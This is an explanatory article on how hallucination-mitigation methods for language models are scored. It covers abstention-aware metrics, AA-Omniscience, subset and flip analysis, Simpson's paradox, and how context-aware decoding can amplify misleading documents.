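# Measuring Where Factuality Methods Fail: Subset Metrics for Hallucination Mitigations

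## What is a factuality mitigation, and how is it scored?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of what came before. It is trained to produce text that resembles the text it learned from, and a false sentence can closely resemble a true one. Models therefore sometimes produce a wrong date, or a court case that never happened, as fluently as a correct answer. People usually call such errors hallucinations. A factuality mitigation ("mitigation" or "method" for short) is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that aims to reduce false statements. To test one, researchers run the same model on the same questions with and without it, and call the run without it the baseline.

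### Factuality and faithfulness

A statement is factual if it is true, and faithful if a particular source supports it, whether or not that source is right. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopt this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, but note that some researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing.

Ji and colleagues distinguish two ways a summary can be unfaithful to its source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination adds a claim that can't be checked against it. Their example is a news text that dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that puts the approval in 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary stating that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the text contains nothing about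 China. They also point out that extrinsic hallucinations may be true, and even useful to the reader.

The literature treats methods for factuality and faithfulness together because many of them try to make the model factual by making it faithful to a document the designer supplies. Text that the model receives along with the question, such as this document, is called the context. The answer the model would give from its weights alone (the numbers fixed in training) is called its prior. A faithful answer is also factual when the context is right, but when the context is wrong, making the model more faithful makes its answers false more often.

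### The families of mitigation

*Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 papers on fact-checking with language models and discusses approaches including retrieval, prompting, fine-tuning and automated self-correction. Training models to abstain and changing how they decode are also factuality mitigations.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents related to the question and adds them to the context, and the model uses them to write its answer. RAG can help most when the model's prior knowledge is missing or out of date.

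Some mitigations change decoding, the rule that turns a model's probabilities into text. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4 after the words "The capital of Australia is", greedy decoding produces the wrong city. These mitigations leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust the probabilities before choosing a token, for instance by raising the probabilities of tokens that become more likely once a document is in the context.

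Abstention means declining to answer and acknowledging that the answer is not known. Developers can train a model further on examples where abstention is the correct response to questions beyond its knowledge. This training is meant to replace false answers with abstentions, and it adds no facts.

The prompting family of methods needs no training. These methods instruct the model to reason step by step before it answers, or to draft an answer, check it for errors and revise it. Working systems often combine several of these families, which makes it harder to tell which one helped.

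### The usual scores

Take a test of N questions. A model answers c of them correctly, p partly correctly and i incorrectly, and abstains on a, so that N = c + p + i + a. Three scores follow directly:

- accuracy = c / N
- share of questions answered falsely = i / N
- accuracy on answered questions = c / (c + p + i)

Papers on abstention usually report risk and coverage. Risk is the error rate among answered questions, or one minus the accuracy on those questions, and coverage is the share of all questions answered.

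Accuracy is by far the most common of the three, and it scores both false answers and abstentions as zero. A guess has some chance of being right, so a model can only gain by guessing rather than abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, says this grading gives AI laboratories an incentive to build models that attempt every question.

All three scores presuppose that someone has decided which answers are correct. Exact match is the strictest rule. It gives 1 if the answer is the same string as the reference answer, usually after the removal of capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P, the precision, be the share of the answer's tokens that occur in the reference, and R, the recall, the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the answer. Then

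F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If each word counts as one token, the answer "Marie Skłodowska Curie" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1 against the reference "Marie Curie". Its F1 is 0.8 and its exact match is 0, even though the answer is correct. It is worse when a false answer scores well, as when "12 May 1931" gets an F1 of 0.67 against the reference "12 May 1932". Rahman and colleagues raise the same objection to overlap measures generally, since a text can share most of its wording with the reference and still be factually incorrect. Many tests now use a second language model to judge whether the answer matches the reference in meaning, although these judges also make errors.

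Long answers need another unit of counting, because a biography of twenty sentences is rarely right or wrong as a whole. The evaluator breaks the text into separate claims, checks each one against a reference such as an encyclopedia, and reports

share of supported claims = supported claims / all claims made

A biography with 16 supported claims out of 20 gets 80%. One with four claims, all of them supported, gets 100%.

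### How the denominator changes the verdict

A hypothetical model answers 60 of 100 short questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 30. The table compares it with two other hypothetical models. To keep the arithmetic simple, no answers are partly correct.

| | Often abstains | Never abstains | Knows most answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 10 / 30 | 70 / 30 / 0 | 88 / 9 / 3 |
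| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| Share of all questions answered falsely | 10% | 30% | 9% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 86% | 70% | 91% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 50 | 40 | 79 |

The model that never abstains scores ten points higher on accuracy than the one that often abstains, but it makes three times as many false statements and does worse in every other row. If the left column were a mitigation and the middle column its baseline, a paper could report the same 200 answers as a failure using accuracy alone, or as a large success using accuracy on answered questions.

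In the row that divides wrong answers by questions not answered correctly, the model that knows most answers gets 75%, against 25% for the model that often abstains. Yet the first model is the best of the three on every other measure, including the plain count of false statements. Its rate is high because only 12 questions are left once its correct answers are excluded, and it answered 9 of those falsely. This row measures how often a model answers falsely when it fails to give the right answer, not how often a user will encounter a falsehood.

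### AA-Omniscience

That row matters because a prominent current test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), reports it as the "hallucination rate". The test has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The model gets no documents or tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A judge then sorts each response into one of four classes. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

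From these counts Jackson and colleagues compute accuracy, c / N, and two further scores:

- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / N

The index runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds as much to the score as a false one subtracts, and an abstention does neither. A model that abstained from every question would get 0. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test, because most of them gave more false answers than correct ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding abstention this way is a limitation, but every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

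The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, though it is easy to misread as a share of all answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. But the article gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to 142% and so cannot both be shares of all answers. With the correct denominator, the model answered falsely on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. That fits the index of 13 in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the highest of any model at the time.

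In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which it says has 3,000 questions. The firm dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 it had already made public, added new ones, and corrected others, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The index is now called the Net Score. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a Net Score of 54, followed by two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

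Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a Net Score of 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions falsely. That is roughly 69% of the 32% it did not get right, and this is its hallucination rate. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a Net Score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%, with only about 5% of all questions answered falsely. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model in the original test, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it also answered about 22% of all questions falsely. The questions differed, so these figures do not rank the two Claude models, but they show that the same share of false answers can produce a hallucination rate of 26% or 69%.

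Which of the two current leaders is better depends on how heavily false answers should be penalized. If the penalty is k, the score is the percentage right minus k times the percentage wrong. The Net Score uses k = 1, so a false answer cancels out a correct one. Jackson and colleagues chose that value within an earlier proposal that left the penalty open. Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon when k is below about 0.54. That may be a sensible penalty for trivia, but it is surely far too low for drug doses, where a suitable penalty would put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead by much more than eight points.

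The hallucination rate can also change a lot while accuracy changes little. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with a modest rise in accuracy. Abstentions and partial answers therefore rose from 8% to 49% of the questions that the model did not get right. Because these are two different models, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one mitigation.

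### Subsets

Accuracy, the hallucination rate and the Net Score are aggregate scores when they are averaged over every question in a benchmark. A subset is a group of questions that share a stated property, such as their topic, whether they have an answer, or whether the model already knew the answer. The six domains of AA-Omniscience are subsets, and Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models across them came from three different laboratories. They conclude that users should choose a model based on the demands of their own use rather than on general performance.

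The same caution applies to a mitigation, where the danger is harder to see because a model is being compared with itself and its average has gone up. Suppose a hospital tests an assistant on 1,000 questions about medicines. Without retrieval, it answers 700 correctly. With retrieval from the hospital's document store, it answers 740 correctly, a gain of four percentage points. But 100 of the questions concern drugs whose recommended dose has recently changed, and the store still holds the old leaflets for these drugs. The model had learned the new doses in training and answered 80 of the 100 correctly without retrieval. With retrieval, it answers only 60 correctly. Correct answers on the other 900 questions rise from 620 to 680, so the aggregate score improves even though the error rate on questions about those drugs doubles from 20% to 40%.

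## How can the average improve while some questions get worse?

In the hospital example, the average followed the larger group of questions. The same arithmetic applies to any mitigation, provided that every question belongs to exactly one subset. Let w be a subset's share of all questions, and Δ the change in accuracy on that subset, in percentage points. With k subsets,

change in aggregate accuracy = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ

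A subset's accuracy times its number of questions gives its number of right answers. Adding these up over all subsets and dividing by the total number of questions gives the aggregate accuracy. Subtracting the aggregate accuracy before the change from the aggregate accuracy after it gives the formula. In the hospital example, accuracy rose by 6.67 points on 900 questions and fell by 20 points on the other 100, so the aggregate rose by 0.9 × 6.67 − 0.1 × 20 = 4 points.

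A subset can lower the aggregate score by at most its share of the test. Suppose 2% of the questions concern drug interactions, and a mitigation takes the model from answering all of them correctly to answering none of them correctly. The aggregate falls by two points, and a gain of just over two points on the remaining 98% offsets this.

### A worked example

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into three states by whether the model's prior and the context are right. In the agreement state, both are right. In the correction state, only the context is right, so the model should follow it. In the resistance state, only the prior is right, so the model should ignore the context. The paper leaves out questions where both are wrong, and so does this example.

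The numbers in this example are invented. A test has 1,000 questions, each with a document. The mitigation is a decoding method that gives the document more influence over the answer. The baseline is the same model with the same documents and ordinary decoding, so it already follows some good documents and some bad ones.

| Subset | Questions | Right before | Right after | Change in accuracy (points) | Share × change |
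|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 700 | 630 (90%) | 637 (91%) | +1 | +0.7 |
| Correction | 200 | 80 (40%) | 150 (75%) | +35 | +7.0 |
| Resistance | 100 | 60 (60%) | 15 (15%) | −45 | −4.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 770 (77.0%) | 802 (80.2%) | +3.2 | +3.2 |

A paper that reported only the bottom row would report a 3.2-point gain. On resistance questions, though, the method loses three quarters of the answers that the baseline got right. A drop this large is plausible, since Jiang and colleagues report exact-match scores below 6% on resistance questions for existing decoding methods of this kind.

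Now suppose someone uses the method with a poorly maintained document store, where 40% of questions fall in the agreement subset, 20% in correction and 40% in resistance. The accuracies within each subset stay as they were. Aggregate accuracy is then 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 68.0% before the mitigation and 0.4 × 91 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.4 × 15 = 57.4% after it. The change in the mix of questions alone turns a gain of 3.2 points into a loss of 10.6.

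### The break-even share

Somewhere between these two mixes the method has no effect on the average. To find that point, let r be the share of resistance questions and keep the other two subsets in their original ratio of 7 to 2. Together, those two gain on average

(7 × 1 + 2 × 35) / 9 = 8.56 points

The aggregate change is then (1 − r) × 8.56 − r × 45. Setting this to zero gives

r = 8.56 / (8.56 + 45) ≈ 0.16

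The method raises the average when fewer than about 16% of questions are resistance questions, and lowers it when more are. A benchmark that supplied only correct documents would have no resistance questions (r = 0), and the method's measured gain would be 8.6 points.

The 16% break-even share depends on the ratio of the other two subsets. At 2 to 1, as with the poorly maintained store, it is about 21.5%. At 8 to 1 it is 9.6%, because there are fewer wrong priors for the document to correct. A model that knows more has fewer wrong priors, so a method that helped an older model could lower the average for its successor, even if it changed accuracy within each subset by the same amounts. In practice those amounts would change too, so the break-even share is a rough guide to when the method starts to lower the average.

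*The Neighbour's Label* (2026), a study of systems that predict what kind of act comes next in a dialogue, measures the effect of leaking material from the test dialogues into the training data. It scores turns that continue the previous act separately from turns that switch to another. With a simple word-based classifier, the leak moved the two scores in opposite directions in all three collections of dialogues. The aggregate score fell in two of the collections and rose in the third.

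Benchmarks also differ in how well their average represents their parts. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that 19 language-model benchmarks differ substantially in how evenly performance spreads across their subdomains. Averages on the less even benchmarks were more likely to overstate a model's general competence. The study measured a model's performance across subdomains rather than how a mitigation changes it, but on an uneven benchmark, a different mix of questions would give a different average.

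### Fixed and broken answers

Dividing a test into subsets doesn't put an end to the cancelling, because answers within a subset can also change in both directions. On the 700 agreement questions, right answers went from 630 to 637. The method may have fixed seven answers and left the others alone, or it may have fixed 37 and broken 30:

| Agreement questions | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
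|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 600 (kept) | 30 (broken) | 630 |
| Wrong before | 37 (fixed) | 33 (still wrong) | 70 |
| Total | 637 | 63 | 700 |

With f fixed answers and b broken ones among N questions, accuracy changes by (f − b) / N, so only the difference between the two affects the score. The rate of broken answers has to be computed separately:

rate of broken answers = b / answers that were right before

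In the table this is 30 / 630, or 4.8%.

Researchers who study model updates call a broken answer a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate for image classifiers as b / N, which here would be 30 / 700, or 4.3%. But *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the same name for the share of previously right answers that broke. The two rates differ more when the baseline is weaker. On the 100 resistance questions, at least 45 answers broke, which is 45% of the questions but 75% of the 60 the baseline got right. Anyone quoting a negative flip rate should state its denominator.

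The published accuracies alone put only loose limits on b. If a paper reports only that accuracy on 1,000 questions rose from 77.0% to 80.2%, the number of broken answers could be anything from 0 to 198, since every broken answer is among the 198 that are wrong afterwards. Accuracies for the three subsets narrow the range to between 45 and 173. Finding the actual number requires comparing the two runs question by question.

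Researchers who have done this have often found many more changed answers than the average suggests. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Jinyuan Zhang (2026) tested ways to teach a visual question-answering model to abstain. One method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but it broke 62 answers and fixed 41.

The largest count of this kind comes from model compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reported that compressed models could match the original's accuracy while many individual answers flipped. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their baselines from public test records. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those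 they got different questions right. Across all 1,707, the median share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. Compression isn't meant to make a model more factual, so these ratios may not hold for mitigations, but they show that an unchanged score is weak evidence of unchanged answers.

A method can also raise accuracy a lot while making many right answers wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) had 29 models revise their own answers without new information. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, revision raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 17.4% to 43.0%. It fixed 381 wrong answers but broke 44, or 19.1%, of the answers that had been right.

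The same study links these rates to the net change. Let A be the accuracy before revision, H the rate of broken answers, and R the share of wrong answers that revision fixes. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

The same weighted sum applies when the questions are split by whether the baseline got them right. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, revision lowered the larger Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 1.1 points, even though it fixed 35.0% of the wrong answers, the same rate as for the small model on GSM8K, and broke only 5.4% of the right ones. The model's starting accuracy was 89.3%, so there were 2,921 right answers to break and only 349 wrong ones to fix. If the small model's rates stayed the same as its starting accuracy rose, revision would begin to lower its accuracy once the starting accuracy passed about 65%. As models improve, a mitigation therefore has to break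 a smaller and smaller share of right answers to avoid lowering accuracy.

Some answers break by chance rather than because of the mitigation. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, from which Yan and colleagues infer that about 5.2% of all images would break if one version replaced the other. A language model that picks its tokens partly at random will also break some answers on a second run. The rate of broken answers is therefore informative only when compared with the rate from running the baseline twice, and significance tests can help distinguish the two. When accuracy stays the same, this noise breaks and fixes roughly equal numbers of answers, so it can't easily explain a subset that loses 45 correct answers and gains none.

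### Simpson's paradox

A method can also be better on every subset and still have the lower average. This reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) traces to papers by the statisticians Karl Pearson (1899) and George Yule (1903). The name comes from a paper Simpson published in 1951.

Suppose we test two methods on the same 100 easy and 100 hard questions. One abstains on most of the hard ones, and the other answers all 200. We score each method by its accuracy on the questions it answers.

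| Right / attempted | Cautious method | Bold method |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 81 / 90 (90%) | 95 / 100 (95%) |
| Hard questions | 3 / 10 (30%) | 40 / 100 (40%) |
| All attempted questions | 84 / 100 (84%) | 135 / 200 (67.5%) |

The bold method scores higher than the cautious method on both easy and hard questions, but its overall score is 16.5 points lower. Each overall score is an average weighted by the share of easy and hard questions the method attempted. Easy questions made up 90% of the cautious method's attempts but only 50% of the bold method's.

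University admissions at Berkeley are a well-known real example. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) gives overall admission rates of 30.35% for women and 44.52% for men, although women had the higher rate in four of the six largest departments. The overall gap arose because women and men applied to the departments in different proportions.

The paradox can't occur when each subset has the same weight in both methods' averages. The difference between the averages is then a weighted sum of the differences on each subset, so a method that does better on every subset also does better on average. Running both methods on the same questions makes the weights equal, as long as every question stays in the denominator. Over all 200 questions, the cautious method gets 42% right and the bold one 67.5%. That comparison gives no credit for abstaining, so it can help to also compare the methods on the questions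 both attempted, which keeps the weights equal too.

Accuracy on attempted questions breaks the condition even when both models take the same test, because each model is scored only on the questions it attempts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality benchmark, reports this score next to plain accuracy. Of two OpenAI models, o3 had higher plain accuracy, but GPT-5 had higher accuracy on attempted questions, with 64.3% against 58.2%. The reported scores imply that o3 attempted about 98% of the questions and GPT-5 about 87%. The two averages don't show whether GPT-5 was more reliable when it answered or skipped harder questions.

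Using the same questions in both runs didn't prevent the failure in the 1,000-question example. The method there really is better on two subsets and worse on the third, and the only way to see this is to report results for each subset.

### Earlier work in medicine and fairness

Research on medical images and on fairness ran into the same problem before language models were widely used. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases, on which a model may do badly without much effect on its overall score. One example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it. The AUC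 was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain, and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had one. The model therefore did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. Medical imaging still has this problem, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the patient data that developers have.

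In fairness research, the subsets are groups of people. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Two existing sets of test faces were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so an average over either would have given little weight to the highest error rates. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call measuring and reporting performance separately for each group "disaggregated evaluation". They also warn that a gap between groups can come from another factor that differs between them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that, when the data come from a biased selection of people, such comparisons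 may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

Most of this work compares groups with one another at a single point in time. Testing a mitigation means comparing each subset's accuracy before and after the mitigation is applied. A subset with 30% accuracy in both runs is hard, but the mitigation hasn't lowered its score. A subset whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% still looks fine next to an average of 80%.

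## What happens when a method makes the model trust its context and the context is wrong?

The 1,000-question example used a hypothetical decoding method that gave the document more influence over the answer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed a real one, context-aware decoding (CAD), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, and many later methods are variations on it. They wanted to stop models from ignoring documents. In their main example, LLaMA gets a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, it still answers "Two", which was true until December 2022.

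### Context-aware decoding step by step

CAD runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and the question and once with the question alone. From the two sets of probabilities, CAD gives each token y the score

score(y) = p_ctx(y) × (p_ctx(y) / p_pri(y))^α

Here p_ctx is the token's probability with the document and p_pri its probability without it. Their ratio is above 1 when the document makes the token more likely. α sets how much the ratio counts, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. CAD rescales the scores to sum to 1, picks a token, adds it to the answer and repeats both runs for the next one. Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for tests in which the context contradicts the prior.

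With invented probabilities, the Argentina question might go like this:

| Next token | Probability without document | Probability with document | Score (α = 1) | Probability under CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 15.5% |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 79.5% |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.0% |

Ordinary greedy decoding would still produce "Two", the most probable token even with the document. But the document has quadrupled the probability of "Three", and CAD amplifies that increase enough to make "Three" the clear favorite. A document that wrongly credited Argentina with four titles could have led CAD to produce "Four" in the same way, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the document is right.

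### When amplification helps and when it hurts

Jiang and colleagues fit CAD and its relatives into one formula, which they call the power family:

q_τ(y) ∝ p_pri(y)^(1−τ) × p_ctx(y)^τ

The symbol ∝ means that the values need rescaling to add up to 1. At τ = 0 the document has no influence, and τ = 1 is ordinary decoding with the document. Values of τ between 0 and 1 mix the two distributions. CAD has τ = 1 + α, so at α = 1 it moves twice as far from the prior as ordinary decoding does.

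The effect is easiest to follow with only two tokens, the right answer and one wrong rival. Their log-odds are the natural logarithm of the right token's probability divided by the wrong token's, so a positive number favours the right answer. In the power family,

log-odds at τ = (1 − τ) × prior log-odds + τ × context log-odds

This is a straight line in τ. The prior and the context fix two points on it, and CAD extends it:

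| Situation | Prior (τ = 0) | Ordinary decoding (τ = 1) | CAD (τ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading document, right prior | +2 | −1 | −4 |
| Helpful document, wrong prior | −3 | −0.5 | +2 |
| Helpful document, very confident right prior | +3 | +1 | −1 |

In the top row, the misleading document already causes a wrong answer under ordinary decoding, and CAD makes the error worse. Counting only these two tokens, the right token's share of the probability drops from 27% to under 2%. The line crosses zero at τ = 2/3, so every method with τ of 1 or more gets this question wrong. Jiang and colleagues show that the crossing always lies between 0 and 1 when the prior favours the right token and the context favours the wrong one.

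The middle row shows the case CAD was built for. The document moves the model toward the right answer, but only to a 38% share, and CAD raises that share to 88%.

In the bottom row, both the prior and the context favour the right answer, but the model gives it a lower probability with the document than without. CAD amplifies that drop enough to flip the answer. At τ = 2, CAD's log-odds are twice the context log-odds minus the prior log-odds, so it gets the answer right only if the context log-odds are more than half the prior log-odds. The higher the probability the model gave the right answer without the document, the higher it must be with the document for CAD to keep that answer.

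*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example of CAD making a correct answer wrong. The question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the document gives the right answer, Michael Gambon. Without CAD, the model answered correctly both with and without the document. With CAD, it answered "Richard Harris", the actor who had died.

### Methods that adjust the strength

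Several later methods vary τ instead of fixing it. *AdaCAD* (2024) replaces α at each token with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they move apart, so τ never drops below 1. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COIECD, which checks whether a token's probability with the document is inconsistent with the model's uncertainty without the document. At its usual setting, COIECD uses τ = 2 for inconsistent tokens and τ = 1 for the rest.

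*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) combines the size of the disagreement with the model's confidence when given the document. The published formula keeps τ between 0 and 1, but Jiang and colleagues found that the public code adds a further push toward the document, which makes τ 1.5 by default.

*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DCRD, which chooses a decoding method once for each question. A small trained classifier uses the model's attention weights, which show how heavily the model draws on each part of the text, to predict whether the document conflicts with the model's prior. If it predicts a conflict, DCRD uses a form of CAD with adjustable strength. Otherwise, it uses ordinary decoding.

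Detecting a conflict between the model's prior and the document doesn't show which one is wrong. When a false document contradicts a confident, correct prior, the divergence is large, so AdaCAD pushes the model harder toward that document than toward a true one the model already agrees with.

### Tests that reward false answers

Many of the usual tests can't reveal this problem because they count following a false document as success. The best known, NQ-Swap, starts from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages that answer them. It replaces the answer in each passage with another name, date or place of the same type, and uses the replacement as the reference answer.

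*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) includes one such question, which asks when Ireland gained its independence from England. The altered passage gives the year as 1971, so NQ-Swap marks the model's ordinary answer, 1922, as wrong and CAD's answer, 1971, as right. NQ-Swap measures faithfulness to the passage, and a high score means a high rate of false statements. CAD raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's exact-match score on NQ-Swap from 9.6% to 37.7%, which means the model repeated planted errors roughly four times as often.

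Such tests are reasonable because their designers want to know whether a model will accept a fact that has changed since its training, and invented changes are much easier to collect than real ones. The score is therefore useful to someone whose documents are more current than the model, but a high score should count against the method for someone whose documents are unreliable.

### TriState-Bench

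Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench to score answers against the truth, whether or not the document is right. Each model gets its own subsets, based on its prior knowledge.

The test set starts with 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Each fact has three phrasings of the same question and two documents, one with the correct answer and one with a plausible substitute. The model first answers all three phrasings without a document. Its prior counts as right if all three answers are right and wrong if all three are wrong. The test set excludes facts with mixed results. Pairing the remaining facts with correct or incorrect documents gives correction, resistance and agreement subsets of 400 questions each.

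The three phrasings make it less likely that a lucky guess will be counted as knowledge. They also exclude every fact the model knows only shakily, so the benchmark doesn't measure how a document affects those facts.

These are the exact-match scores, in percent, for Llama2-13B, a model from Meta. ARR is Jiang and colleagues' own method.

| Decoding | Correction | Resistance | Agreement | Average |
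|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (greedy) | 86.50 | 1.75 | 93.75 | 60.67 |
| CAD | 66.00 | 0.50 | 72.50 | 46.33 |
| COIECD | 80.00 | 1.00 | 84.00 | 55.00 |
| AdaCAD | 85.25 | 1.75 | 93.25 | 60.08 |
| CoCoA | 80.25 | 1.50 | 85.50 | 55.75 |
| ARR | 84.25 | 17.00 | 93.75 | 65.00 |

Ordinary decoding failed on 393 of the 400 resistance questions, but the average of 60.67% obscures this. Across all four models in the main test, no earlier contrastive method scored above 3.5% on resistance.

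Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the false document itself, though, not from these methods. With ordinary decoding, the models scored only 1.00% to 5.25% on the same questions, while three of the four got between 72% and 92% right without any document. CAD then removes most of the few correct answers that remain. For example, all four models answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without a document, but "Lyon" with ordinary decoding when a document said it was Lyon. These baselines had far fewer correct answers to lose than the one in the 1,000-question example, which got 60% of its resistance questions right.

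CAD also scored lower than ordinary decoding on correction questions, the subset it ought to help, for all four models. Given the correct document, ordinary decoding usually answered these questions correctly already. CAD therefore had few errors to fix, like the one in the middle row of the log-odds table, and many right answers that it could make wrong.

### A router and its hidden loss

Adaptive regime routing (ARR) can move τ in either direction. At each token, it compares the model's highest token probability with the document to its highest without the document. If the model is more confident with the document, ARR sets τ between 1 and 2. Otherwise, it sets τ between 0 and 1, which pulls the answer back toward the prior. The Jensen–Shannon divergence determines how far τ moves.

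ARR raised resistance scores to between 15.75% and 33.25%, depending on the model. These scores were much higher than those of the other methods, but still well under half of what the models could answer with no document. ARR uses confidence as a sign of truth, but a fluent false document can also make a model confident.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that ARR does this without giving up correction or agreement. On correction, however, it scored 2 to 4 points below ordinary decoding for three of the four models, and only Llama3-8B improved. A bigger loss appears in their results on other benchmarks. This is the exact-match score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba:

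| Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | ARR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.35 | 48.38 | −11.97 |
| TabMWP (arithmetic on tables) | 37.50 | 37.00 | −0.50 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 28.98 | 29.98 | +1.00 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 39.15 | 44.90 | +5.75 |
| TriState-Bench | 58.83 | 63.25 | +4.42 |
| Average | 44.96 | 44.70 | −0.26 |

ARR loses about a fifth of the model's correct answers on Natural Questions, but the average barely changes. Jiang and colleagues describe the result for this model as within 0.26 points of ordinary decoding, which is true only of the average. The pattern is milder for Llama2-13B, whose Natural Questions score fell by 3.1 points while its average rose by 0.1. The documents in Natural Questions are supposed to be correct, so a likely explanation is that ARR sometimes pulls the model back toward a wrong prior. The published scores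 can't confirm this because they don't separate questions by whether the model's prior was correct.

### Wrong answers and badly formatted ones

Exact match also exaggerates some of these losses. Strong amplification can distort the length of an answer, because the model stops by generating an end token, and amplification can change that token's probability. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B correctly answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75. At τ = 2, it copied a whole sentence from the document that began with Sudan and then estimated the number of pyramids. This longer answer is still correct, but it scores 0 on exact match.

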